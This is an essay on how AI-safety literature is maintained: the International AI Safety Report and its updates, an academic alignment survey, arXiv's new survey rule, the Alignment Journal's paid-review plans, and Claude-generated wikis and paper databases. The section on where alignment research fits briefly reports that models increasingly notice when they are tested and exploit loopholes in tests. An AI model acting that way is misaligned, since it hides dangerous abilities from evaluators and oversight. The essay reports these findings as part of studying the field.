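The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first edition, including the rules for disagreement. The panel meets at least twice while an edition is being prepared, and Bengio and the secretariat try to get its members to agree. If the members can't agree, Bengio decides, and he has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Panel members then see a nearly final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

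The UK government intended to review these rules before later editions. Its notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still describes the right to record a dissent.

The panel gives only technical feedback, so no government can block a sentence or be made to pretend to agree with one. This seems a good arrangement for a report that has to come out on time, but it commits governments to less. A minister who dislikes a finding can fairly say that the country never approved it.

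The procedure requires the writers to report disagreements among experts and the reasons for them. In the interim report, they wrote that some experts thought AI progress would probably slow down, while others thought it could become extremely rapid. *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, describes the report as an overview of current understanding rather than a set of confident conclusions.

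### Editions and key updates

The full editions and the interim report each came out shortly before an international summit on AI:

| Date | Publication | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul, May 2024 |
| January 2025 | First edition | Paris, February 2025 |
| October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and risks | None |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | None |
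| February 2026 | Second edition | India, February 2026 |

Summits give the report's writers a deadline and an audience, but AI developers don't follow the same schedule. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by the chair and lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gives the reasons for the first update. Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete in half of their attempts had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year. Three companies had also released models with extra protections because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological or other weapons. By October, the January edition was out of date on all of these points.

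Bengio called the first update a "bridge" to the next full edition, in a statement that appears in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second update came out on 25 November, only ten weeks before that edition, so it was current only briefly. It may still have been worth publishing separately, since a policymaker could more easily read a short document on safeguards than find the relevant pages in a long one.

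There seems to have been no update since then in 2026, and no announcement of a third edition. AI now advances more in the same number of months than it did a year earlier, so the report goes out of date faster. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). If the team waits for it, the third edition will come about 16 months after the second, which came a year after the first.

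### Where alignment research fits in

The 2026 edition has no section named after alignment. A reader looking for it would probably start with the eight pages on loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a kind of malfunction. Possible remedies come much later, in a 12-page section called "Technical safeguards and monitoring". That section is part of a 50-page chapter on risk management, which also covers company practices, open-weight models, and how society can prepare for harm.

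"Safeguards" is a broader term than "alignment". Bengio and colleagues list among the year's key developments the safeguards companies added to stop novices from getting help with biological weapons. A model that gives such help is doing what its user wants, so training it to follow its user more faithfully would worsen the problem. They also list a problem that alignment researchers do study. Models had become more likely to notice when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

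The section's twelve pages can't cover much of the field. The Shallow Review for 2025 divided technical safety research into about 70 agendas, so each would get about a sixth of a page even if the section covered nothing else. Agent foundations, which BlueDot dropped from its course, has no obvious place in the section because the Report covers general-purpose systems that already exist or may exist soon.

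Under the report's procedure, sources should be high-quality but don't have to be peer-reviewed, so the writers can use preprints and company reports. They could in principle also cite a good forum post, but they would have to judge its quality themselves.

Policymakers probably most need to know whether the safeguards work. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* partly answers this for company policies. The number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled in 2025, but the frameworks' effectiveness in practice was uncertain. A researcher who wants to know who is working on a particular safeguard, or which ideas people have already abandoned, would do better with the Shallow Review.

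### Too cautious, too narrow, too close to government?

Detailed public criticism of the Report seems scarce, which is a little surprising for a document that so many governments support. In an early and fairly dry verdict, the Canadian business publication The Logic called the interim version "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and summarized it as concluding that AI was moving very fast but it wasn't clear where.

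For the second edition, Bengio's team used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts, which partly addresses the complaint. According to the executive summary, though, progress up to 2030 could still plausibly slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically, which doesn't give policymakers much to plan around. But the experts did disagree, and the writers would have had to hide this to sound more decisive.

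The narrower scope is easier to fault. The first edition covered bias and privacy alongside loss of control, which few syntheses do, and research on AI ethics and AI safety was already badly divided. Bengio argues that careful analysis helps most where uncertainty is greatest, and that a new UN scientific panel would cover the broader concerns. This is reasonable, but the panel published nothing on them until July 2026, five months after the narrower edition.

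The 2026 edition has sections on jobs and human autonomy but none on the concentration of power. Bengio might mind this gap. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he worried that people pay too little attention to how AI could entrench monopolies or help politicians hold on to power.

Companies and government nominees commented on the draft of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and the writers used their feedback where needed, according to the UK government's page for the report. The same page's claim that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" therefore can't be literally true, though it is more convincing if it means that neither had control. The secretariat does have some room for influence, because it advises on who should write, coordinates edits after the panel's comments and helps make the text suitable for policymakers.

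In 2024 AISI listed the interim report as the third of its own "products", after software for testing models. This looks more like a new agency showing off its work than evidence of interference, but it suggests that the institute didn't see the Report as entirely separate.

Bengio's other work raises a different problem, because the Report is supposed to be neutral on policy and he has the last word on its text. He runs LawZero, which does research on AI safety, and he campaigns in public. In September 2026, he told the UN Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

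The usual reply is that Bengio keeps his roles as chair and researcher apart. In the Transformer interview, he answered some questions as chair and others only as a researcher. The Report also carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily represent his views. Neither the separation nor the notice would reassure someone who already distrusted him, but the range of opinion among the writers might, since Kapoor and the other skeptics would presumably object if the text presented only Bengio's views.

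### What still depends on a few people

The writers are the easiest to replace. Clare and Prunkl took over from Privitera and Mindermann and published a full edition a year after the first. The panel doesn't depend on individuals either, because its seats belong to countries. Australia's member was Bronwyn Fox for the first edition and Liming Zhu for the second, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* and its page for the later edition.

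A country can also choose not to nominate anyone to the panel. The United States took part at Bletchley but isn't among the 29 countries on the 2026 panel. American researchers and companies still wrote and reviewed parts of the edition, so its technical quality probably didn't suffer much. But most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and a government that didn't nominate anyone has less reason to pay attention to the findings.

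A Conservative UK government commissioned the Report, and the Labour government that replaced it in 2024 kept it going. In early 2025 the government promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term home, which they don't seem to have done. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned in November that AISI's work relies on voluntary cooperation and access to talented staff, and that both need protection. The warning was about the whole institute, whose main job is testing AI models. If money or staff ran short, a literature review like the Report would be easier to cut than the testing.

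Bengio would be the hardest person to replace. Many scientists could manage the work, but far fewer could persuade 29 countries to nominate experts and get OpenAI and its competitors to comment on a draft. The 2024 procedure gives the chair ultimate responsibility but has no rule for choosing a successor, and Britain's promise that he would continue covered only 2025.

The obvious replacement for the Report is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its preliminary findings on 1 July 2026. Moving the work there would solve the problem of Britain's support, but the work would still depend on Bengio almost as much, because he co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The move would also leave less room for alignment. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, including agriculture, child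 safety and human rights, and technical safeguards would have to compete with all of them for space.

If the mandate lapsed and nobody took over, the existing editions would stay useful for a while. The license for the 2026 edition lets anyone reuse most of the text with credit, so another group could legally update it. That group would still have to recruit over 30 writers, and it would have no summit where it could present the result. Alignment researchers would lose little, since they could find most of the material elsewhere. Officials in smaller countries would probably lose more, because many of those countries have no institute like AISI to read the research for them.

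## Academic surveys and the Alignment Journal

The International AI Safety Report needed a request from governments, but academics write surveys unprompted, partly because surveys help their careers. Hiring and promotion committees look at researchers' publications and citation counts. A survey needs no experiments, and later authors often cite it instead of the dozens of papers it covers.

Updating a survey does much less for its authors' careers than publishing it. A new version normally keeps the old title, so it adds nothing to their publication lists, and it takes time they could spend on a new paper. They have a reason to revise the survey while a journal is considering it, because reviewers may demand changes, but that reason disappears once the journal accepts it.

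### A survey with a promise to update it

Jiaming Ji of Peking University and 24 co-authors posted *AI Alignment* as a preprint at the end of October 2023 because they thought the field lacked an up-to-date systematic survey. They divided research into "forward alignment", which means training AI systems to behave as people intend, and "backward alignment", which means checking whether the training worked and governing the systems accordingly. The results of the checks then shape the next round of training. The survey is over 50 pages long, excluding references.

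Ji's team announced *AI Alignment* on an online forum. They said they had used mainly academic sources and some forum posts, and asked readers to point out anything missing. One reader thought it was pretty good, though "a grab bag of things", and particularly liked the short explanations of how people might supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check.

The team promised on the first page to keep updating the survey. They also promised a "constantly updated" companion website with tutorials, papers and blog posts.

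They did revise the survey at first. By February 2024 they had added material on weak-to-strong generalization, which means using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. OpenAI had published its first results on this only in December. They had also added a section on social questions, such as whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree, and the survey now had 823 references. In October they had reported as "the latest news" that Britain would host an AI safety summit. In February they described the summit as a past event, but put it in London instead of Bletchley Park.

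*ACM Computing Surveys* published the survey in October 2025, two years after the first preprint. Parts of the preprint were out of date by then. In the February 2024 version, the best-known open models were Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna, and the main examples of outside safety testing were GPT-4 and Claude 2. A newcomer could still learn the basic ideas from it, but would get an old picture of the systems researchers were trying to align.

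The team's upkeep of the website is harder to judge. The Peking University group behind the survey created a public code repository, PKU-Alignment's *AlignmentSurvey* (2023), on 1 November 2023 and, as of May 2025, had last changed it the next day. But the group notes on the repository's front page that the repository isn't the main focus and directs visitors to the website, so it may have kept the site going without touching the repository.

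Some of the survey's authors were also doing other research, which can earn recognition that fixing links on a companion website does not. In July 2025 they won a best paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, for research on why language models resist alignment training.

### arXiv stops taking unreviewed surveys

On 31 October 2025, arXiv, the repository where Ji's team had posted their preprint, announced that it would no longer accept computer science review articles without peer review. Authors now have to show that a journal or conference has accepted the article, and workshop review generally isn't enough. The same applies to position papers, which argue for an opinion.

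arXiv blamed a flood of submissions. Language models had made such articles quick to write, and hundreds of reviews were arriving every month. Most were little more than annotated bibliographies, with no real discussion of open problems. arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and they didn't have time to pick out the good ones. Officially, arXiv had never promised to take review articles at all. Moderators had let them in at their discretion when there were few of them and most were good.

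The rule makes sense for the moderators, but it could do harm in a field that moves this fast. If it had applied in 2023, and the journal had taken just as long, Ji's team couldn't have put the survey on arXiv until some time in 2025. They could have posted it on their own website, as the Shallow Review's team does with theirs, but fewer people would have found it there. The Shallow Review's team starts partly from a search of arXiv, so they could miss a survey that appears only on a university web page.

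Authors may also try to get around the rule by adding a small experiment and calling the result a research paper. The rule is probably most likely to hurt careful surveys by junior academics, who need a recognized publication and can't easily wait two years for it. A journal that could review a good survey in a month or two would solve most of this problem.

### The founders and their board

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026. Riedel, a senior research scientist at NTT Research's physics and informatics laboratory, had already built the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database with Angelica Deibel. MacKinlay previously worked at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. They hope to publish papers about a month after submission, though they don't expect to manage this at first.

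Riedel and MacKinlay considered founding a conference instead of a journal, since conferences matter more in machine learning. But a conference takes papers only once or twice a year, and somebody has to organize the event. Conferences also draw many of their reviewers from the people submitting papers, whereas Riedel and MacKinlay want reviewers from neighboring fields such as mathematics and economics.

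The Alignment Journal has a board of eight senior editors, who decide what to publish and set editorial policy by consensus. One is Vanessa Kosoy, who with Alexander Appel originated infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Larks left out of two annual reviews. Another is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at MIT. A separate board of seven advisers includes Paul Christiano, who helped originate the training of language models on human feedback. The managing editors, Riedel and MacKinlay, are in charge of operations and strategy, and two other people handle software and administration.

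The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the journal's first year, with extra money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind support from Riedel's employer. The nonprofit Principles of Intelligence, which runs a research fellowship, is the legal host until the journal can become independent.

In their most recent announcement, Riedel and MacKinlay said they were inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It isn't clear whether they did.

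### Paying reviewers

Peer reviewers are normally unpaid and anonymous, so they have little reason to be quick or thorough. In *An Alignment Journal* (April 2026), Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues proposed paying reviewers and, by default, publishing their names once a paper is accepted. Reviewers would stay anonymous while discussing the paper with its authors, so that junior researchers could criticize senior ones.

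They had tried payment on a smaller scale for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference:

| | ODYSSEY | Proposed for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Useful review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Twice the standard rate |
| Early delivery | No bonus | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |

Under the proposed rates, someone who reviewed a 20-page paper to an ordinary standard within three weeks would earn $600. An excellent review within two weeks would earn $1,200, or $1,500 with the abstract. The ODYSSEY scheme cost about $850 per paper. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable for the journal, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

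The trial gave only weak evidence that paying reviewers works. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies, and the conference's deadlines may explain that promptness just as well as the payment does. When the founders described the trial, they hadn't yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought of the scheme.

Payment also creates problems. Editors may be generous to their friends, and reviewers may resent being told that their work was merely useful. Some people can't take the money, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and foreign students on certain American visas. The founders would let them give it to charity, but admit this is a much weaker incentive. They are willing to stop paying if the payments do more harm than good.

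### Abstracts by reviewers

Journals usually tell readers that reviewers accepted a paper, but not what else the reviewers learned about it. The founders want one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a second abstract, to be printed beside the authors' own. It should explain the paper's weaknesses, its relation to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it.

One of the ODYSSEY papers shows why this could be useful. In it, Demski studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have picked before learning about its situation. Demski wanted to show when such an agent would not want to change its own way of deciding. In the original abstract, Demski criticized earlier proofs for relying on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the new theorems also rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics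 might be disappointed. Herrmann still recommended the paper to people interested in the theory or in how to compare decision theories.

This is close to what Shah did in the Alignment Newsletter, which also gave readers an outsider's view of each paper. Other people wrote some of the entries, but Shah had to find time to write most of them. At the journal, a different person writes each abstract after reading the paper closely and seeing the other reviewers' objections, so no one person has to keep writing them every week.

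The reviewers have less freedom than Shah had. The Alignment Journal told ODYSSEY's reviewers to describe particular flaws and avoid an overall verdict. Authors can ask for changes, and under the journal's plan they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording with the reviewer and the editor. An editor who has just spent $3,000 on reviews won't want a withdrawal, and a reviewer might soften a criticism to avoid one. There was very little conflict over the abstracts at ODYSSEY, which could mean they were either fair or just polite.

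Each abstract also covers only one paper, so a reader of 50 abstracts would still have to work out how the papers fit together.

### A small role for automation

Riedel and MacKinlay intend to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, since they couldn't enforce a ban. They plan only modest automation themselves. According to the Alignment Journal, software would check new submissions for errors that an editor can quickly confirm, and would suggest reviewers the editors might not know. The journal might also buy a specialist AI report on each paper for about $30. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reports, so that it didn't influence their first impressions.

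One reader wanted a filter for poor machine-written papers. Riedel replied that the editors expected to reject these by hand for now, and would build automatic tools if their number became a burden.

The founders based their plans partly on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where nearly 23,000 papers each received one AI review. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. But about half of the reviewers said the AI had missed things that people would catch, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. The AI was weak at judging whether a paper was new or important.

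A reviewer abstract consists largely of such judgments, so it made sense to leave it to people. That may soon change, because the trial used models from 2025 and later ones are much better at research.

### Philosophy, scope and duplication

After the first announcement, one reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy, including work that wasn't yet clear even to its author. One of the founders replied that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. The founder added that publishing work with less objective standards was risky for a new journal in a technical field, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it. But the founder conceded that a journal that excluded the work that mattered would be pointless, and asked for examples of the kind of paper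 the reader had in mind.

The editors later published a scope that includes moral philosophy and allows a conceptual argument if it is "precise enough to be wrong." This is a reasonable compromise, though most of what the reader wanted would probably fail the test, and early, confused work on a hard question still belongs on a forum.

Another reader thought "theoretical AI safety" would be a more accurate name, and the published scope supports this. Editors will reject new benchmarks and datasets, capability tests without a theoretical advance, and interpretability studies without formal claims. They are also unlikely to consider governance work for now. These exclusions rule out a large part of current safety research, so the journal can't yet cover the whole field. It would suit Kosoy's work and agent foundations, which newsletters, reviews and courses have tended to leave out.

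The narrow scope is also the founders' main answer to concerns about duplicating existing venues. They want papers that deserve more careful assessment than a blog post gets but have little chance at a machine-learning conference. The journal could still overlap with The Unjournal, which pays for public evaluations of research, mostly in economics and policy. In April 2026, The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026) asked whether the organization could cover more technical AI safety without repeating the journal's work. The two should be able to avoid this, since David Reinstein, The Unjournal's founder, helped write the new journal's plans.

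The Alignment Journal will accept synthesis that contains no new results if it offers real insight, but it will reject "surveys without deep synthesis" without review. It would almost certainly reject an index like the Shallow Review, and it might accept a survey like Ji's only if the editors saw more in it than a well-organized collection of material.

The journal requires every submission to be available as a preprint, but arXiv requires a computer science survey to pass peer review first. Together, these rules would keep a new survey out of both. The editors therefore make exceptions for types of paper that the usual repository won't accept, and a survey the journal published could then go on arXiv.

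### Who would keep it going?

Riedel is in a better position with the journal than with the earlier database, which was a side project with no staff. If Riedel left now, MacKinlay could continue, and the senior editors can already choose papers and appoint new colleagues. The founders plan to hand their work to permanent staff and eventually to an editor-in-chief. They have also said accepted papers will stay online if the journal closes.

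Two people are still doing much of the work of setting up the Alignment Journal, and the plan to pay reviewers doesn't extend to editors, who have to find reviewers, settle arguments and read the submissions. The founders know the risk and cite *Distill*, an admired online machine learning journal whose volunteer editors suspended it in 2021, largely because of burnout. The new journal won't publish the elaborate interactive articles *Distill* was known for, which should save a lot of effort, but it will still need editors who are willing to keep working for free once the journal is no longer new.

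The journal's other weakness is money. Sending 100 papers a year to reviewers at $3,000 a paper would cost $300,000 in fees alone, and the journal would have to pay even for reviews of papers it rejected. One founder expected plenty of funders to be interested if the journal succeeded, and thought the question wouldn't matter if it failed. That seems too optimistic. Readers thought highly of Shah's newsletter and Larks's reviews, and AI Safety Support closed while waiting for an answer about a grant. A journal also needs several years to earn a reputation, and the founders announced funding for only one.

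Even if the journal lasts, its surveys will go out of date. It publishes a permanent version of each paper, and when authors expand a conference paper, extra background and references don't count as enough new material. If the editors apply the same rule to surveys, Ji's team would get no more credit for a careful update there than anywhere else. The board could fix this by inviting authors to write a new edition every few years and counting it as a new publication, but its published duties don't yet include commissioning anything.

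## Reference works written by AI

Academics gain little from updating a survey and volunteers get tired, but a language model can rewrite a page at any hour for a few dollars. In principle, the field could stop relying on people like Shah and Larks. Two people have tried something like this on a large scale. Ozzie Gooen, who built the AI Safety Papers app, used Anthropic's model Claude to write a wiki of at least 676 pages. According to a notice on the wiki, active maintenance ended in May 2026, about a year after it began. The other, a newcomer to AI safety, had Claude read and label nearly 4,000 papers.

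### How Gooen made the Longterm Wiki

Gooen started the Longterm Wiki in 2025 at his nonprofit, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). It covers AI risks, safety research, organizations, people and laws. Gooen called it somewhat opinionated and said it was meant to represent the outlook of a typical longtermist, someone who gives great weight to how the distant future turns out.

Gooen generated the pages with a collection of scripts and Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit files and run programs. A basic page cost about $3 to $6, and a nicer one perhaps $10 to $30. Stampy's fellowships, by comparison, cost roughly $330 in grants for each published answer. Gooen's prices presumably leave out his own time, but the difference is still large.

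Every page had an importance rating. Claude also estimated many percentages and letter grades, and Gooen warned readers that a figure without a citation might well be a guess.

Longterm Wiki also had a schedule for updating each page, at intervals from a week to three months. The numbers in the schedule fit a simple formula:

priority = (days since last update ÷ planned interval in days) × (rating ÷ 100)

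The rating is apparently the page's importance. These are some of the entries from mid-February 2026:

| Page | Planned interval | Days since update | Rating | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of alignment research agendas | 3 weeks | 47 | 78 | 1.75 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 1 week | 51 | 23 | 1.68 |
| CHAI | 3 weeks | 51 | 38 | 0.92 |
| AI alignment | 3 weeks | 14 | 88 | 0.59 |
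| Agent foundations | 3 months | 47 | 65 | 0.34 |

For the first page, 47 divided by 21 and multiplied by 0.78 gives 1.75. The formula is sensible because a minor page that is left long enough eventually overtakes an important one. But it does not include whether anything has happened. The page on FHI, the Oxford institute, had a three-week interval even though the institute had closed in 2024.

More than 60 pages were overdue, many by only two days but some by about four weeks. Gooen was still working on the wiki then, so automation alone evidently wasn't enough to keep pages on schedule. Money may have been part of the problem. Updating every page about every six weeks would cost roughly $16,000 to $33,000 a year if each update cost as much as a basic new page. Updates may well cost less, and even the higher figure is less than half of what Stampy was spending after its cuts. But someone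 would have to fund the updates every year, on top of the one-time cost of a few dollars to create each page.

### A 98% accuracy rate

The wiki's own system flagged 159 of the 676 pages, nearly a quarter, as having a high risk of hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. The count dates from no later than May 2026, when maintenance stopped. It can't be used as an error rate because the system flagged pages for risk without confirming that they contained errors.

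A separate system compared individual records with their sources. A record might be a citation or a single fact, such as an organization's revenue. In May 2026, Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* gave these results for 10,239 records:

| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 7,562 | 74% |
| Had some issue | 1,363 | 13% |
| Impossible to verify | 1,314 | 13% |

The site advertised an accuracy rate of 98% above the results, calculated by dividing the number of confirmed records by the total of confirmed, contradicted (141) and outdated (28) records. This left out about 1,200 other records with issues and all the records the system couldn't verify. Of the records it could verify, about 85% were fully right. That's a respectable result for pages that cost a few dollars, but a reader who trusted the 98% figure would check far too little.

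A language model also did at least some of the checking, and it could make mistakes too. In an April 2026 example from Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, checked a citation on the wiki's page about reducing hallucinations. The citation was to a study of chatbots that answer questions about cancer. Haiku found that the study supported the claim but that the reference number belonged to something else, and marked the record as partly correct. Such records don't seem to count against the 98%.

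The site labelled the 141 contradicted records "Fix now". Some of the checks date from 18 May, and active maintenance ended that month. It's unclear whether anyone fixed the records.

### Why the wiki stopped

On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) that the institute would do no new research and develop no new software. He had felt particularly short of money for computing and had become more concerned that very advanced AI might arrive soon. Google DeepMind had also offered him a job in AI safety, which he judged more worthwhile than continuing QURI. He had employed a researcher and later a software engineer, but wrote that for the last year QURI had "mainly been me". His departure left QURI with no full-time staff.

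In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he listed three software tools that QURI would keep running and two that it would close. The wiki is on neither list, so his reasons for stopping work on it can only be inferred. They were most likely the same as his reasons for putting QURI into maintenance mode, since the wiki's maintenance ended only weeks before he announced the new job. QURI had enough funding for servers and basic upkeep for at least four years, but not for rewriting hundreds of pages every few weeks.

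One reader offered to take over QURI and estimated that their plans would need about $1 million over two years. Gooen was willing to talk, but replied that there wasn't much to take over besides the software tools, a simple brand and a small community that knew its history. He also warned that raising even much smaller budgets had been hard. Neither mentioned the wiki, although it may be the easiest of QURI's projects for an outsider to restart. A successor would need the scripts and a budget for running the models, and could start with the list of contradicted records.

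Until someone does, the wiki will probably age faster than an ordinary reference work, because so much of it is about current events. The pages on OpenAI and on American state laws were supposed to be updated weekly, but by early December 2026 they had missed more than 25 updates.

### A newcomer's database of 4,000 papers

The second project came from a former trader who had spent about a month learning AI safety from scratch. The trader wanted to find papers that used a particular method or dataset, and found ordinary search poor at this. The result, described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, was a database made in four steps:

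1. Claude searched for AI safety papers and for existing lists of them, which produced about 350.
2. The trader collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in all.
3. Claude picked out about 3,000 that it was confident were really about AI safety.
4. Claude read these, wrote a summary of each, tagged it and recorded details such as authors and year.

The database later grew to nearly 4,000 papers. Claude also scored each one for novelty, ease of application and computing needs, though the trader advised readers not to give those scores much weight.

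The trader began with Claude Opus 4.6 and switched to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 once the number of papers became clear, so Sonnet did about 70% of the work. The total cost doesn't seem to be public. The trader also doesn't seem to have checked a sample of the summaries against the papers, which is a pity, since one careful person could check a hundred in a week or two.

Claude judged several times as many papers as Riedel and Deibel had, but their disagreement with Steinhardt about which papers belong in such a database would apply here too. Steinhardt could criticize Riedel and Deibel's rule for including papers because they had published it. The trader reported only that Claude was confident about the papers it kept, so critics have much less to evaluate.

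The title also overstates what the method could deliver. The method excluded any paper that cited only two of the original 350, however important, and the trader acknowledged a bias toward whatever was on the first list. Papers from 2020 and 2021 were especially likely to be missing. Readers soon found that the database had nothing from *Distill*, the suspended machine-learning journal, and lacked two papers from the website where the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and his colleagues publish. Another reader thought a single category for adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attacks, was too broad to be useful.

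Forum posts were the largest gap, since they rarely appear in citation records. The trader later added a note that work on including them was under way. Readers can also submit missing papers. It's hard to tell whether the trader still updates the database.

The trader thought that most of the papers in the database existed to advance academic careers and did little to make AI safer. Even so, the database was useful for finding datasets for another project, on removing political bias from a Chinese model. This was a real but small test of the database as a finding aid, and the person who used it had also built it.

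### Better ways to measure the errors

*IAPS*, a study that mapped technical safety research at AI companies, used GPT-4o to help sort papers. A researcher checked the field they knew best and found that the published file omitted about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability papers from the period and wrongly put two others in that category. A co-author replied that GPT-4o's categories weren't final and that the team had reviewed them by hand. That reasonably addresses the two wrong labels, but reviewing labels doesn't reveal which papers are missing from the list.

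A later project avoided most of this problem by starting from complete lists. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), the project used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences from 2019 on, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Visitors to the website can read the model's reasoning for every paper. The project excludes everything published elsewhere, including on the forums.

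Neither project tested the kind of text a person gets by asking a chatbot to review the literature. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It has 950 starting questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The model has to cite a source for each factual claim, then answer follow-up questions in the same conversation. An automated judge searches the web for evidence and decides whether the claims are supported. Fan and colleagues warn that language models still make plausible but unsupported claims, and that the problem grows in longer conversations because early errors lead to later ones. Newcomers have this kind of conversation when they ask for an overview and then keep asking about the most surprising part of it.

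But even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model could write a good literature review. A review can cite a real source for every sentence and still leave out the most important paper, or treat a discredited result as current. To measure these failures, someone would have to ask specialists what a review of their subject should contain, then check AI-written reviews against their answers. Nobody seems to have done this for alignment research.

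The available figures are also about old models. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Haiku 4.5 from 2025, and *HalluHard* came out in February 2026, so it can't have covered anything newer. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the error rates on the Longterm Wiki may not apply to a wiki generated today, but only checking would show whether the errors have gone.

### Do shared digests still matter?

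Suppose a researcher wants to know what people have tried with sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a neural network's internal activity into more understandable parts. Before language models, the researcher needed a maintainer to have written about them, preferably recently. Now a model can search for the papers and summarize them in a few minutes, at whatever level the researcher likes. Nobody has to keep the summary up to date, because the next person can ask for a new one.

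This is a strong argument against paying people to write ordinary summaries. It also fits the ratings from Shah's readers, who put his summaries above his opinions, because summaries are what models do best.

Asking a model for a summary works less well for readers who don't know what to ask. A beginner who has never heard of agent foundations won't request a summary of it. Beginners can ask a model what they should know about, but the model then has to make a selection, and will probably rely on the lists, courses and reviews that people have already made. The trader's database and the Shallow Review both began partly from existing lists. If people stopped making them, models could still follow citations, but those give little help with forum posts or with work too new to have been cited.

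Private summaries also make errors harder to correct. The Shallow Review's invented titles were public, so its team could fix them for everyone. If a chatbot invents the same titles in a thousand separate conversations, each reader has to discover the mistake alone. A shared page also lets researchers who disagree start from the same description of the work.

Another question is who answers for the text. A reader once asked about a figure of 36% on the wiki's page about the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. Gooen traced it to a report on 22 signatories who had died, eight of whom had kept the promise, so the figure was right. He reminded the reader that he wasn't "directly writing this wiki" and recommended being a bit paranoid about specifics, but he would presumably still have corrected a mistake. Since May, a reader with the same question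 has had no obvious person to ask.

Better models could take over much of this checking. An agent could work through the contradicted records, look for missing papers and ask researchers for corrections, and it might keep at it longer than a tired volunteer would. Somebody would still have to decide what the reference work was for, pay for it and notice if it stopped working. These tasks take far fewer hours than Shah's newsletter did, so a part-time maintainer could probably manage them. The risk is that one person, who can now build what used to need a team, will be the only one who knows how to run it.

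Language models have made shared digests less necessary for looking things up, but they may make shared collections of sources more valuable. Gooen and the trader both expected people to use their work through another model, which would search the collection and pick out what was relevant. For that purpose, a complete and correct collection matters more than pleasant prose.

Such collections still depend on volunteers. To add forum posts, the trader turned to Stampy's dataset of alignment research. In the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, the dataset's maintainer said that the public copy was out of date and that they were the main bottleneck to fixing it. They hoped to return to it after finishing two other things, but weren't ready to promise.

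## How far the work depends on a few people

Stampy's dataset of alignment research went out of date because its maintainer had other things to finish first. Shah and Larks also ran short of time, and nobody replaced either of them. Projects in medicine, biology and open-source software often depend on one or two people too, and researchers have measured how long that work lasts and what happens when somebody leaves. Nobody seems to have done this for alignment, where the evidence is about a dozen cases.

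### The cases side by side

The first five projects in this table have stopped, or appear to have.

| Project | Start | End or latest update | Regular workers | Payer | Reason for stopping | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | April 2018 | July 2022 | 1 main writer | Unclear; helpers could choose to be paid | Busy and tired | None |
| Larks's annual reviews | 2016 | 2021 edition | 1 | Nobody | Time, conflicts of interest, large donors | None; Shallow Review does part of the job |
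| TAI Safety Bibliographic Database | December 2020 | May 2021 (license only) | 2 | Nobody | Not given | None |
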